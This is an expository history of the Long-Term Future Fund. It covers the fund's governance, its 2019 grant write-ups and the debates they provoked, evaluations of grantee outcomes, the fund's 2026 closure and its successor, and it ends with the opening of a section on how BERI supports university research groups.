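EA Funds began operating independently of CEA in December 2020, according to *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA* (2020). CEA had closed EA Grants, the programme Beckstead had been counting on to fund small projects, and redirected its applicants to EA Funds. After a private search for new managers, the Long-Term Future Fund's committee in March 2021 consisted of Asya Bergal as chair, Habryka and Gleave, according to *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021).

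In 2021 the committee replaced its fixed rounds with rolling decisions and let grantees decline a public report. *July 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues that was published late, announced both changes. Several people had told EA Funds that they weren't applying because they didn't want a public write-up. Someone asking for help with living costs or mental health might reasonably worry about what a future employer would find. The fund wanted to become a default source of money for individuals, and it couldn't do that if some of them were afraid to apply.

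One reader thought the loss of transparency was a problem. It certainly hurt donors, who could no longer see everything their money paid for, and the conflict-of-interest procedure had relied on public write-ups to disclose conflicts. But the fund was also making many more grants, about five a week in the year to March 2023, and its part-time managers couldn't have written as much about each one as Habryka used to.

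Bergal later took a job at Open Philanthropy while still chairing the fund. In August 2023, Caleb Parikh of EA Funds announced in *EA Funds organisational update* that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy wanted more separation, and that Bergal would step down as chair that October. The change was a late response to the overlap that Larks had complained about at the start.

### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

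The same team of managers also makes grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which focuses on catastrophic risks from AI. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a more formal method than the 2019 committee used. One manager, the principal investigator, writes an assessment of the application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers read the assessment and add their own scores. The application is approved if its average score is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Reviewers then check approved applications for legal problems, and almost all pass.

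Because the managers' scores are averaged, one strong objection can act as a veto when few managers score a grant, but not when more do. If the average must exceed 2.5, and one manager gives −5 while everyone else gives +5, the grant fails with three scorers (an average of 1.67) or four (2.5) but passes with five (3). A mild objection counts for much less. Scores of +5, +5 and −1 average 3 and would pass, while three scores of +2 would fail. The method favours projects that a few managers love over projects that everyone finds acceptable, which suits a fund that expects many of its grants to fail and a few to matter a great deal. The votes aren't fully independent, because the other managers see the principal investigator's assessment before they score.

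### Back to CEA, and the closure

EA Funds and CEA were both still projects of the charity Effective Ventures. When it began to wind down, they decided to leave together as one organisation under CEA's name. They announced the plan in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, with a target date of 1 July 2025. EA Funds paused its grantmaking for June and July to complete the move.

Loïc Watine became director of EA Funds in January 2026. In an EA Funds post three months later, he admitted that some applicants had waited too long for decisions and that the funds had done too little fundraising. He concluded that each fund needed a full-time head. His model was the Animal Welfare Fund, which had increased its annual fundraising from about $3 million to about $10 million after just over a year under full-time leadership.

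Parikh, who by then led the Long-Term Future Fund, disagreed about what makes a good grantmaker. He thought that full-time grantmakers lose touch with research and with running organisations, so they have trouble backing good ideas that aren't yet respectable. The fund had tried to avoid this by using managers who spent most of their time on such work. Both men have a point. The Animal Welfare Fund's growth is good evidence that full-time staff raise more money, but weaker evidence that they choose better grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's delays, from Beckstead's sixteen months onwards, arose largely because its managers had other jobs.

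In August 2026 the managers closed the fund. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that other funders now ran large programmes for small AI safety grants, and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. He had also grown tired of the legal constraints. Many of the grants he was keenest on went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, and these created the most legal risk for CEA. Over time he began to take CEA's limits into account when deciding which grants to consider. He thought the limits were reasonable but did not want to work under them. CEA's power to refuse a grant probably affected the fund more by changing what he considered than through the occasional refusal.

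The managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. Some of it will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share evaluators. Habryka founded the platform and was also a manager of the fund, so Lightcone agreed to waive its 5 per cent fee on the money. A reader replied that personal ties were a bigger problem than fees. The reader expected many recipients in such a small field to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, and thought this was acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

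About $0.9 million more went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which CEA houses and Lowe Lundin runs full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. The managers chose not to pass on the old name because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. Lundin's team makes grants to individuals and new organisations, typically between $10,000 and $150,000. It plans to publish quarterly reports that include private grants only in the totals. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) also treats it as a new fund. Giving What We Can had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund since 2023 but won't recommend the successor until it has evaluated the new team's grants, which it plans to do in early 2027.

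## The 2019 grant writeups and the disputes over them

In November 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund's new committee explained some of its first grants in a single paragraph each. Five months later the managers published *Long-Term Future Fund*, a report of many thousands of words on 23 grants, most of it by Oliver Habryka. The report showed which arguments had persuaded the managers and where they had doubts. It drew more than 180 comments on the EA Forum, and many readers argued back.

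Applications for the round had been open for a month when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived, so the managers reopened applications for another two weeks. About a hundred people and organisations applied. The managers recommended grants worth $923,150, nearly ten times the November total.

### A grant with its doubts attached

Habryka thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback to the people they supported and the people they turned down. He admitted that there were other arguments for some of his grants that were easier to defend in public, but he gave the reasons that had actually moved him and apologised that some would be hard to follow.

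His account of a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner is a good example. Turner, a doctoral student in computer science, lived on a teaching assistantship and wanted more time for AI safety. He worked on impact measures, which are attempts to define mathematically how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so that its designers can limit the change. With such a limit, a system told to make paperclips should make a few thousand and leave the rest of the world alone.

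Habryka admired how Turner had got into the field. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked for criticism early, and started on open problems before finishing the usually recommended background reading. He had quickly produced new work, some of it with DeepMind's safety team, and Habryka wanted other newcomers to follow his example. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on what he considered the core problems, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process and not of his research direction. Other researchers whose judgment he trusted were excited about the work, and without their support he would have given less or nothing, partly because he worried about drawing attention away from better approaches.

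Donors who read this writeup knew that the fund was betting on a person and relying on the opinions of researchers whom Habryka didn't name. A conventional explanation would probably have left out both facts. The writeup was less comfortable for Turner, whose funder had said publicly that his main idea would probably not matter much.

Doubts also affected the size of some grants. The forecasting site Metaculus asked for $150,000 and got $70,000, because Habryka worried that nobody worked on it full-time. He called MIRI one of the most competent teams in the field but recommended only $50,000, since it already had solid funding and he thought extra money would achieve less there.

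### Harry Potter for mathematics medallists

The most criticized grant was $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction of about 2,000 pages by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Its characters solve problems by forming hypotheses and dropping them when a prediction fails. Mikhail Yagudin, who applied on behalf of a Russian effective altruism group, wanted to give copies as prizes to about 650 competitors at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg.

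Habryka argued that the book had brought a substantial number of the field's best people into it, including some of that round's grantees and some of the fund managers. He expected olympiad competitors to be exceptionally able, and young enough that they hadn't yet chosen a university or a career. He was least sure about the team, because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong recommendation for him. But Yagudin was working with the people who had printed the Russian edition and with SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, and Habryka thought little could go badly wrong.

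A commenter, Morgan, replied that effective altruism promises evidence and careful analysis, and that the fund had offered neither. Morgan argued that if the managers wanted recruits, they could have used introductory books on effective altruism, which cost much less than $43 a copy, or a free link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. If they wanted to teach reasoning, medallists seemed to Morgan to need it least. Morgan expected newcomers who came across the grant to lose faith in the whole movement.

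Other readers worried that people who think the book is badly written, or who dislike fan fiction, might think less of the ideas behind it. One commenter believed that managers should make such a grant privately or not at all. Several also doubted that a teenager would start a four-volume set and suggested handing out only the first part.

Habryka answered that recruitment wasn't the aim, and that trying to persuade school pupils to join a movement would be wrong. The olympiad organisers had read the book, liked it and wanted to give it away, which they wouldn't have done with an advocacy text. Ben Pace, who worked with Habryka on LessWrong and had helped draft the write-ups, argued that medallists still had a lot to learn about thinking clearly on questions with no fixed answer. Habryka thought a large set would make a better impression as a prize than a booklet, though he called the choice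 close.

Yagudin's replies were slightly at odds with Habryka's. He agreed that the book had little to do with effective altruism and hoped that a leaflet and the summer programmes would make up for it. He also answered one of Morgan's complaints, that his group had promised the books before it had the money, by clarifying that it had only asked the organisers whether they would want them if a sponsor turned up.

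The grant's cost-effectiveness is easier to defend than the critics allowed. If the books brought one competitor into AI safety who would otherwise have done something else, the fund would have spent $28,000 to recruit that person, slightly less than it gave Turner for part of a doctorate. But nobody knew whether 650 free copies would recruit even one person. Habryka's evidence came from people who had found the book themselves and loved it, and he had no figures for readers who received it unasked.

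### The burnout project and the missing $48,000

EA Funds recorded payments of $875,150 to 21 recipients, $48,000 less than the managers recommended. The gap consists of $28,000 for the books and $20,000 for Lauren Lee's project to prevent burnout.

CEA rejected only Lee's project. CEA was still deciding whether to fund the books when a private donor paid for them.

Lee had taught for about two years at CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning. She proposed one-to-one sessions with people and organisations working on existential risk, along with workshops and articles, and she wanted time to test her ideas. Habryka couldn't judge the quality of her work himself and relied on people he trusted. He also favoured the grant because he thought organisations in the field paid too little for their staff to build up savings, so people who left had little time to find their next role. He said he probably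 wouldn't recommend renewing the grant after six months without an exciting new direction.

One commenter, who supported the book grant, thought this one was much weaker. They said the fund could reasonably take a risk on a newcomer, but someone with two years in the field should have more results, and much of the plan resembled what CFAR already did. They also thought organisations had a history of applying lower standards to members of the San Francisco Bay Area community. Others accepted that people between jobs needed support but thought it should come from elsewhere. One suggested the EA Hotel, a house in Blackpool that gave people working on effective altruist projects almost free lodging and cost about $7,500 per person per year to run.

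The grants for the books and the burnout project raised the question of what donors thought they were funding. Morgan complained that effective altruists recommended EA Funds to beginners as the sensible default while the managers made long-shot grants. Habryka replied that the first reason the fund's web page gave against donating was the fund's preference for early-stage projects, and he offered to make the wording clearer. He was also happy to support projects that fell within another fund's area. The managers gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow after the sister fund for movement-building had turned it down. CEA rejected Lee's revised proposal as out of scope, which suggests that it took a narrower view of the fund's purpose than the managers did.

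### Keeping the Center for Applied Rationality open

The largest grant of the round was an unrestricted $150,000 to CFAR. Habryka thought its introductory workshops had done a great deal of good. He credited them with making people already working on existential risk more competent, drawing others into the field, and spreading useful habits of argument such as "double crux", in which two people look for the underlying claim that would change both their minds.

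Habryka was much less sure about CFAR's future. Several founders and early staff had left or stepped back, the remaining staff seemed to find the introductory workshops unexciting, and CFAR was struggling to attract talented people. But it had skipped its autumn fundraiser while it investigated mistakes it had made over a panel that settled community disputes. Habryka thought skipping the fundraiser was the right decision, and he didn't want that to force CFAR to lay off staff before the next grant round, when he hoped to know more.

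Some commenters asked why a funder with so many concerns would give CFAR so much. One thought the managers should insist on a smaller staff, and another wanted CFAR to be able to survive on workshop fees alone. A CFAR donor disagreed, arguing that free places helped it reach influential AI researchers who had no interest in effective altruism. Habryka preferred to give unrestricted money and say openly what would stop him from giving more. He thought conditions encourage an organisation to do the minimum and hide its problems, and that outsiders can easily demand changes that turn out to be mistakes.

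This was a reasonable argument for a rescue, but about a sixth of the money went to an organisation whose future Habryka admitted he hadn't had time to understand. In a note added after publication, he disclosed that LessWrong received operational support from CFAR, which technically made him a CFAR employee, and that he worked one floor away from its offices. He didn't think this had softened his criticism, though he felt slightly more reluctant to speak harshly of individuals. Nobody else on the committee published an opinion of the grant.

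The managers recommended another $150,000 for CFAR that August, but the fund never paid it. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) listed CFAR among applicants who had found other funding or changed their plans.

### Strangers, friends and Roam Research

Habryka said he had rejected some promising applications because he didn't have the hours it would have taken to assess the applicants. He thought this was probably why the grants favoured people the managers had already come across. One reader found this understandable but very unfortunate, and wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker made no difference. Another suggested judging proposals blind.

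Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 recipients he wrote about. Indirect evidence mattered a lot, such as a recommendation from someone with good judgment or a record of sensible posts on a public forum. He expected a proper check of an unknown applicant to take five to ten extra hours, and he thought the average grant would do harm without one. If half of a hundred applicants dropped out early, checking the other 50 would have taken 250 to 500 hours, on top of the roughly 80 hours the committee had already spent on overhead for the round. He didn't think people with the right judgment could spare that much time from their main jobs.

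The reader thought two people working full-time for a month was a reasonable amount of work for distributing nearly $1 million. Someone else proposed spending 5 per cent of the fund on a permanent secretariat, which would have come to about $46,000 that round. Habryka was open to hiring part-time help, but he argued that the fund already gave more attention to each dollar than almost any other grantmaker in the field, since Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing grants worth at least $100 million a year. He was probably right, but small grants need more attention per dollar, so the comparison isn't very reassuring for a fund that existed to make them.

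The August round showed how much personal ties still mattered. The Long-Term Future Fund's (2019) report on the EA Forum has four write-ups by Alex Zhu. In three, he declared that the recipient was a friend or had shared a home with him. One covered a $10,000 grant to Roam Research, which makes a web application for linking notes. Zhu and its chief executive had been housemates for a few months.

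Zhu initially doubted that Roam would ever have active users. He changed his mind after the chief executive showed him the company's recent progress, and by the time the report came out he was using the product and recommending it to friends. He also quoted a MIRI researcher who claimed that the note-taking method behind Roam had doubled his productivity. The money went towards general running costs, including expenses for the chief executive, one employee and several contractors.

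The grant was odd in two ways. No second manager published an opinion on Roam, although Habryka contributed a separate assessment of another of the three recipients, who had been living with Zhu when the fund made that grant. Roam was also a company. In April, when a commenter asked why the fund gave money to small companies instead of investing in them, Habryka had replied that owning part of another organisation would be legally awkward for the fund, and that he didn't know whether a charity could do so. Donors would therefore lose their money if Roam failed, while any profits would go to its owners. Zhu was betting that a better tool would make safety researchers more productive, which is possible, but one user's claim is weak evidence for it. The grant may still have been a sensible gamble, since it was only $10,000.

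### Did candour do more harm than good?

Many readers were delighted with the April report. One found it more informative than a typical GiveWell report, but feared that making Habryka defend 14 long write-ups against rude comments would discourage anyone from writing more of them. Another compared the critics to a parent who, when a grown child finally calls, complains that the child never calls. This commenter predicted that the thread would make people less willing to become grantmakers or publish their reasons, and even less willing to discuss them.

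A prospective applicant disagreed, arguing that managers who decide where the movement's money goes need criticism to improve and should learn to value it even when it is unfair. Someone replied that a post with over a hundred comments needed better feedback rather than more. Habryka sided mostly with the critics. He wanted people to feel free to share a gut reaction without first turning it into a proposed rule, provided they presented it as a reaction and not a verdict. Weeks later he was still happy with how the discussion had gone.

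The public criticism was harder on some of the grantees. One commenter summed up several of the grants in a sarcastic phrase each, describing a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles as paying for "unsuccessful youtube videos". Miles made videos explaining AI safety, and another user pointed out that his work on the popular channel Computerphile often reached hundreds of thousands of viewers. Miles had plenty of defenders, but someone with a less visible record might not have had any. Grantees also couldn't withdraw a public assessment of their abilities, while a manager who got tired of the criticism could stop writing. Worries like these later led the fund to make public reports optional.

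Habryka also offered public feedback to any unsuccessful applicant who asked for it in the thread. He had worried that the EA Hotel was courting the press, but its founder explained that journalists had turned up unannounced and that he had refused about twenty requests since. Habryka conceded that his criticism was mostly wrong. The correction was useful because other funders may have had the same false impression.

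His feedback to ALLFED, which prepares to feed people after a global catastrophe, was more troubling. Besides questioning its priorities, he reported bad experiences with parts of its team and said others had told him similar things. ALLFED answered his points at length and asked him to send the details privately. Donors could read the accusation but had no way to check it, so he would have done better to leave it out.

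The fund declined Jeffrey Ladish's request for money to study how civilisation might recover from a collapse. In a long comment, Habryka listed the questions that would change his mind, which helped to clarify the research question. Ladish later reported that he had spent a couple of months on the subject, concluded that only states could do much about it, and moved on to other risks.

### The cost in hours and what readers got for it

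The write-ups took more than one volunteer's time. Habryka and Pace discussed the grants at length, divided them up, wrote separate drafts and revised these until they matched Habryka's thinking. Aaron Gertler helped edit the August texts. Habryka also spent hours answering questions in April, and he offered more feedback than he had time to give. One unsuccessful applicant was still waiting for a promised reply as the next round of grants approached.

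The detailed writeups let donors judge how the managers thought. One reader used them to try to measure the value of the April round, which no one could have attempted with one-paragraph explanations. The reader counted the grants that neither individual donors nor Open Philanthropy would have found, and got 20 of the 23, worth $673,150. Without the grants that readers had disputed most, the count was 16, worth $535,150. These figures are probably too high, because two private donors funded the grants that CEA did not pay, and another CEA programme had considered supporting a camp for aspiring AI safety researchers that the fund paid for.

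Habryka estimated that each grant cost CEA about $2,000 to process, and he corrected his arithmetic after commenters found errors in it. Commenters also questioned the $10,000 minimum he used to justify turning away small requests. They argued that a $5,000 grant could easily be worth $2,000 in processing costs, and that a minimum encourages applicants to ask for more than they need.

By August Habryka had seen how easily readers could misunderstand him, so he warned them not to conclude from his criticisms that he disliked the grants. He had a highly positive opinion of the round as a whole, though he estimated, very roughly, that it was 25 per cent less cost-effective than April's. He also said that he could only choose among the people who applied. He often backed a project because it was one of the few in a neglected area and passed "a moderate bar for quality", even though he could imagine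 a better one. It was useful for donors to know that this standard was more modest than talk of finding the best possible use of a donation implied.

The managers did much less to check whether their reasons were good. In April a reader asked how they would follow up on the grants and what success would look like for each. Habryka wanted to do this but said the fund lacked the time. He planned to look closely at past results when grantees reapplied, which would tell him little about those who had left the field.

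## Independent researchers and small projects: what the grants bought

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund mostly paid for people's time. A typical grant gave one person around $30,000 to do research, study or build something. Apart from legal requirements, the only condition was that the recipient spend the money on roughly the project described in the application. Most of the evidence about the results comes from an outside evaluation in 2021 and a few later spot checks.

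### Sizes and purposes

The Long-Term Future Fund granted $1,290,847 to 34 projects in its April and August 2019 rounds. The median grant was $30,000, and eight projects received that amount. Four grants were below $20,000 and five were above $50,000. The table sorts the projects by main purpose, using the lists that EA Funds published for April and the fund published for August.

| Main purpose | Grants | Total | Examples |
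|---|---|---|---|
| Research by one person | 13 | $452,000 | Part of a doctorate or postdoc, independent work, a research assistant |
| Video, fiction, coaching, community and other projects | 7 | $259,000 | AI safety videos, productivity coaching, a community centre |
| Unrestricted support for organisations | 3 | $250,000 | CFAR, MIRI, Ought |
| Software | 4 | $177,000 | Forecasting platforms, a note-taking application |
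| Events and training camps | 4 | $110,000 | A two-day careers workshop, a one-day biosecurity summit |
| Full-time study | 3 | $43,000 | Machine learning before a PhD |

A $30,000 grant let Alex Turner teach less during his doctorate. Shahar Avin, who ran role-playing exercises about AI strategy, received $40,000 for a research assistant and other costs. Sören Mindermann had a doctoral stipend of £15,000 a year at Oxford and asked for enough to roughly double it, so that he could spend less time comparing prices and travelling. He received $36,982, which the managers expected to last about two years.

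Some of this work was cheap. Alex Zhu, one of the managers, expected $30,000 to support Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's mathematical research for about a year and a half, or $20,000 a year. Five years later, Linch (2024) estimated in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years, or about $100,000 per person-year.

The average grant grew and then shrank. Grants in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) averaged a little over $61,000, as did those that *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reported for the second half of that year. The average fell to about $37,000 across the 327 grants that Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported for January 2022 to April 2023.

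### An outside evaluation in 2021

Ozzie Gooen, who built forecasting software with two of the fund's grants, suggested reviewing how its early grantees had done. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) did this for the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, which had ended at least two years earlier. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and compared what he found with the fund's stated purpose for the grant. He also counted similarly valuable work by grantees who had changed plans.

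| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Gooen's two grants are probably among them.

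Eleven of the 23 grants (48 per cent) met or beat expectations. If the six grants about which very little was known had all gone well too, the figure would be 74 per cent. Sempere wrote of a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants (41 per cent). He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund making risky bets. One reader thought that so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk. Another noticed that six grants had done better than expected and six worse, which suggests that the managers' expectations were about right on average.

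People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do had "significantly better" results. Sempere thought this might favour having people start unpaid, show they can do the work, and get paid later, though he saw drawbacks. He wrote that individuals had done better than organisations, although the sample contained few organisations. Conferences and workshops had generally taken place as planned. Researchers with vaguer plans seemed to have done worse, but he admitted that he might be calling plans vague because they had failed.

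The evaluation has serious limits. More than a third of the money went to grants Sempere could find very little about. At first he took finding nothing as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grantees, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He made almost all the judgments alone. He kept his notes on individual grants private, apart from two examples, because some of his reviews might be wrong and a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Readers therefore can't check how he sorted the grants. He had no comparison group, so his percentages can't show whether the fund chose better than another funder would have.

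### From application to result

Robert Miles, one of the two published examples, received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views when he applied, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one grant a year, though two grants of $39,000 would come to about 8 cents. Miles also received around $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund was only partly responsible for the videos, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected. He had no data on whether the videos led anyone to work on AI safety, which matters more than views. In a later EA Forum discussion, one commenter knew of people who credited Miles's videos with their decision to do so. Asya Bergal, the fund's former chair, listed him in *Reflections on my time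 on the Long-Term Future Fund* among the grantees who stood out.

The other example is Kocherga, a Moscow café where customers pay for their time instead of their drinks, and where a group interested in reasoning and effective altruism held events. Vyacheslav Matyuhin's team received $50,000 to hire two people and grow. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, described the café as financially self-sustaining. But the team had applied for help with current expenses until the café made a profit, and Matyuhin later told Sempere that the grant had kept it going until 2020. It then became financially independent and moved online, with 8 to 12 events and 100 to 120 registrations a week, compared with about 100 people a week before the grant. Sempere judged it as successful as expected, and thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier. So the money seems to have preserved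 the project without making it much bigger.

Orpheus Lummis received two grants. The first, in November 2018, was $4,500 for an AI safety "unconference" in Montreal, held just after a big machine learning conference. Habryka thought the idea was good enough to fund even if Lummis ran it only moderately well. Attendees gave positive testimonials. Sempere almost certainly put the grant in his top category, because that category's total ends in $500 and no other grant in the two rounds would account for this.

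The next spring Lummis got $10,000 to study before starting a PhD. The plan was to reimplement well-known learning algorithms, work through textbooks, join a reading group and start a public index of AI safety papers. Habryka felt less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended in the round. He hadn't had time to look into the reviews he had heard of Lummis's work, but he accepted less checking because the sum was small. Sempere's sample contained one study grant, presumably this one, but he kept its rating private.

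The results are even harder to trace for three researchers who each received $30,000 in April 2019 for "deconfusion", an attempt to clarify the basic concepts of AI safety. Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to learn from biology why most mutations don't kill the organism or wreck its ecosystem, even though both are extremely complicated. He hoped the answer would help people build AI systems that can try new things safely and cope with unfamiliar conditions. Anand Srinivasan, Zhu's former business partner, hoped to prove limits on what AI systems can represent. Such a limit seems obvious for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which can represent board positions and future moves but nothing as complex as a plan to seize power. David Girardo used category theory and theoretical neuroscience to look for the mathematical building blocks of abstraction.

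Zhu gave almost the same reasons for recommending all three. He said their directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. A MIRI researcher had also recommended Girardo. MIRI's researchers were supposed to assess the quality of the work, but the fund's explanations included no date or standard for the assessment and no commitment to publish it. Donors therefore had no practical way to learn whether the $90,000 was well spent. Zhu left the committee in early 2020. According to *Long-Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020), the fund then looked for managers with research backgrounds in AI safety and strategy so that it could evaluate such applications more carefully.

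It is difficult to say what the grants to Ought and Metaculus bought. The managers gave Ought $50,000 although they thought it needed staff more than money. They wanted to reduce its dependence on two funders, and their earlier grant was partly meant to show what sort of organisation the fund would support. The forecasting site Metaculus, which then had about 10,000 registered users, planned to add private groups and to link related questions into a network. Habryka hoped its $70,000 would help it hire someone to run the project full-time, but he left the choice to Metaculus. He thought the hard part of running any forecasting platform was getting people to use it. A team led by Matt Fallshaw, the fund's chair, had already built a prediction site that few people used.

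### Why the results are hard to interpret

The most basic difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the money. Turner was already in the third year of his doctorate and had designed his impact measure the previous summer. He would very probably have carried on without the grant, with less time for research. Even if his thesis was excellent, the fund could take credit only for the extra research time.

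This also complicates Sempere's finding about experienced grantees. People with a track record are the most likely to succeed, but they are often also the most likely to have done the work without a grant. A better test would follow some of the people the fund rejected, especially those who narrowly missed out. There were many rejections to draw on, since between 2022 and early 2023 the managers turned down about half of the applications that remained after they had screened out the weakest.

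The success rate is also a poor guide to total value if a few grants matter far more than the others. If one of Sempere's 23 grants had done $4 million worth of good and the rest none, the success rate would be 4 per cent, but the group would have returned about five times its cost. If each had done $40,000 worth of good, every grant would have been a success, but the group would have returned only about 1.1 times its cost. Sempere agreed that failing to estimate total value was among the post's main weaknesses. One reader wanted an extra category for extreme successes and suggested that the note-taking company Roam might belong in it, but Roam received its grant in August 2019, after the rounds Sempere studied.

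Grantmakers have continued to reason this way. When EA Funds launched the Long-Term Future Fund's successor in 2026, it expected most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional big success to make up for the rest. The reasoning is plausible, but it could be used to excuse nearly any run of failures unless someone identifies the big successes. Bergal's list is one attempt to do so. Besides Miles, it includes the prediction site Manifold Markets, the researchers David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy, and SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Of the 34 projects in the 2019 rounds, only Miles's is on her list, though she joined the fund after those rounds. She didn't estimate how much good any of them had done.

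Missing reports are a further problem. Of the 327 grantees from January 2022 to April 2023, 52 asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. They may have had good reasons, but an outsider like Sempere would have had nowhere to start in checking on them.

### Later checks

In July 2022 the fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to make and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Nearly two years later, the EA Forum post *Review of past grants* reported no sign of the game online. The company had released one game, a city simulator, in 2020 and had since abandoned it. The post also reported other disappointing grants, including some to video makers who had produced almost nothing and independent researchers who hadn't published a paper, but didn't name the recipients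 because they were individuals. It gave no count, so these examples don't show how often grants failed.

The manager who had assessed the application agreed that the grant looked bad in hindsight. He said that money had been abundant in 2022 and good projects hard to find, and that $100,000 would pay for only two to five months of engineering at market rates. Another manager said that grantees sent progress reports every six months, which the fund used when they applied again. The fund hadn't paid Lone Pine in stages, and this manager said that setting criteria for staged payments could double the time needed to assess an application. The fund also hadn't asked for the money back, because the manager believed the company had put in the hours it promised.

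The post's author thought donors expected the kind of analysis that GiveWell does for global health charities. The manager who had assessed the game said nobody could provide that for work on the long-term future, and told anyone who wanted it not to give to the fund. He was probably right about the limits of measurement, but checking whether a game exists is much easier than measuring its effect on human survival. A commenter suggested spending about 2 per cent of the money on an outside evaluator. At $1 million a year, that would come to $60,000 for three years of grants, which seems modest for a fund that relied so heavily on its managers' judgment.

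Even a successful project's influence is hard to measure. The commenters compared Lone Pine's game with an earlier one about an AI that makes paperclips, which attracted 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it, but another knew several people who had discovered the field's ideas through it and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

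The managers also wanted more evidence on study grants, and planned to have outside groups do some of the evaluations to reduce bias. Someone who spent at most twenty minutes looking up about 18 past recipients of early-career grants found at least 14 doing clearly relevant work, and couldn't tell what the other four were doing. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the 14 would be doing such work without the fund.

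Giving What We Can generally prefers pooled funds run by specialists in this area, partly because impact is so hard to measure, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*. Its decision to rely on the Long-Term Future Fund therefore endorsed the managers' judgment more than any measured results.

### Should a fund pay people to work alone?

The managers disagreed about independent work. One thought it was hard to do great work alone and wanted applicants to explain convincingly why no organisation would suit them. Others worried more about bad incentives in established institutions, especially universities, and were more willing to fund people outside them.

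Low cost is a strong argument for these grants. For $10,000 the fund could see what Lummis did with a period of full-time study, and if it went badly the loss was small. Linch also argued that AI safety needed researchers outside the major AI companies, and funders who could balance those companies' influence. Grants can also help people between jobs. Tegan McCaslin had just left AI Impacts, a research group, when the fund gave her $30,000. As with Lauren Lee, Habryka wanted her to have time to find her next role. He had read only a little of her research and said it wasn't the reason for the grant. If she applied again, he would want to look much more closely.

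The obvious drawback of independent research is isolation. Without colleagues to notice when a project is going nowhere, a researcher may not hear this until the next grant application. The fund sometimes arranged a substitute for colleagues. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been offered an internship at MIRI, was to stay in regular contact with its researchers and get feedback from them. The fund had no systematic way to help grantees find their next funding, beyond letting them reapply and sometimes passing applications to other funders.

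A small fund may also attract projects that better-informed funders have rejected. The sister fund for movement-building, for instance, had rejected Kocherga, even though Habryka considered that fund a slightly better fit. But Jacob L., who was building a private forecasting platform for AI researchers, already had money from BERI and EA Grants and came to the fund only because of logistical problems with them. Habryka gave him $27,000 without assessing the project in detail, since BERI and the Future of Humanity Institute had already done so.

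Grantees took risks too. Jacob L. had left a master's programme to work on the platform full-time. In August 2019 the fund gave Stag Lynn, a former mathematics olympiad medallist from Latvia, $23,000 to spend a year improving his skills. Zhu thought Lynn would do more good that way than by finishing his undergraduate degree, although Zhu wasn't yet clear what projects Lynn would take on. If the year led nowhere, the fund could absorb the loss, but Lynn would be left without a degree.

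## How BERI supports university research groups

Many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees had money but no colleagues. BERI mostly helps people in university research groups who have colleagues and willing donors but struggle to turn donations into staff and equipment.

### From request to purchase

Universities have hiring and purchasing rules to prevent fraud and favouritism. A professor who wants a programmer for six months may have to write a job description, fit it into a fixed salary scale and advertise the post, and by then the project's needs may have changed. When Open Philanthropy first supported BERI in 2017, it had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help.

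BERI avoids this because it is a separate charity with its own bank account and payroll. The arrangement works roughly like this:

1. A research group applies for support, and BERI checks that its work helps to reduce existential risk.
2. A donor gives money to BERI, either for general use or for its work with that group.
3. The group asks BERI for something it needs.
4. BERI pays the supplier, or hires the worker and deals with the contract and the payroll.
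5. The group uses the equipment, or directs the worker's daily tasks.

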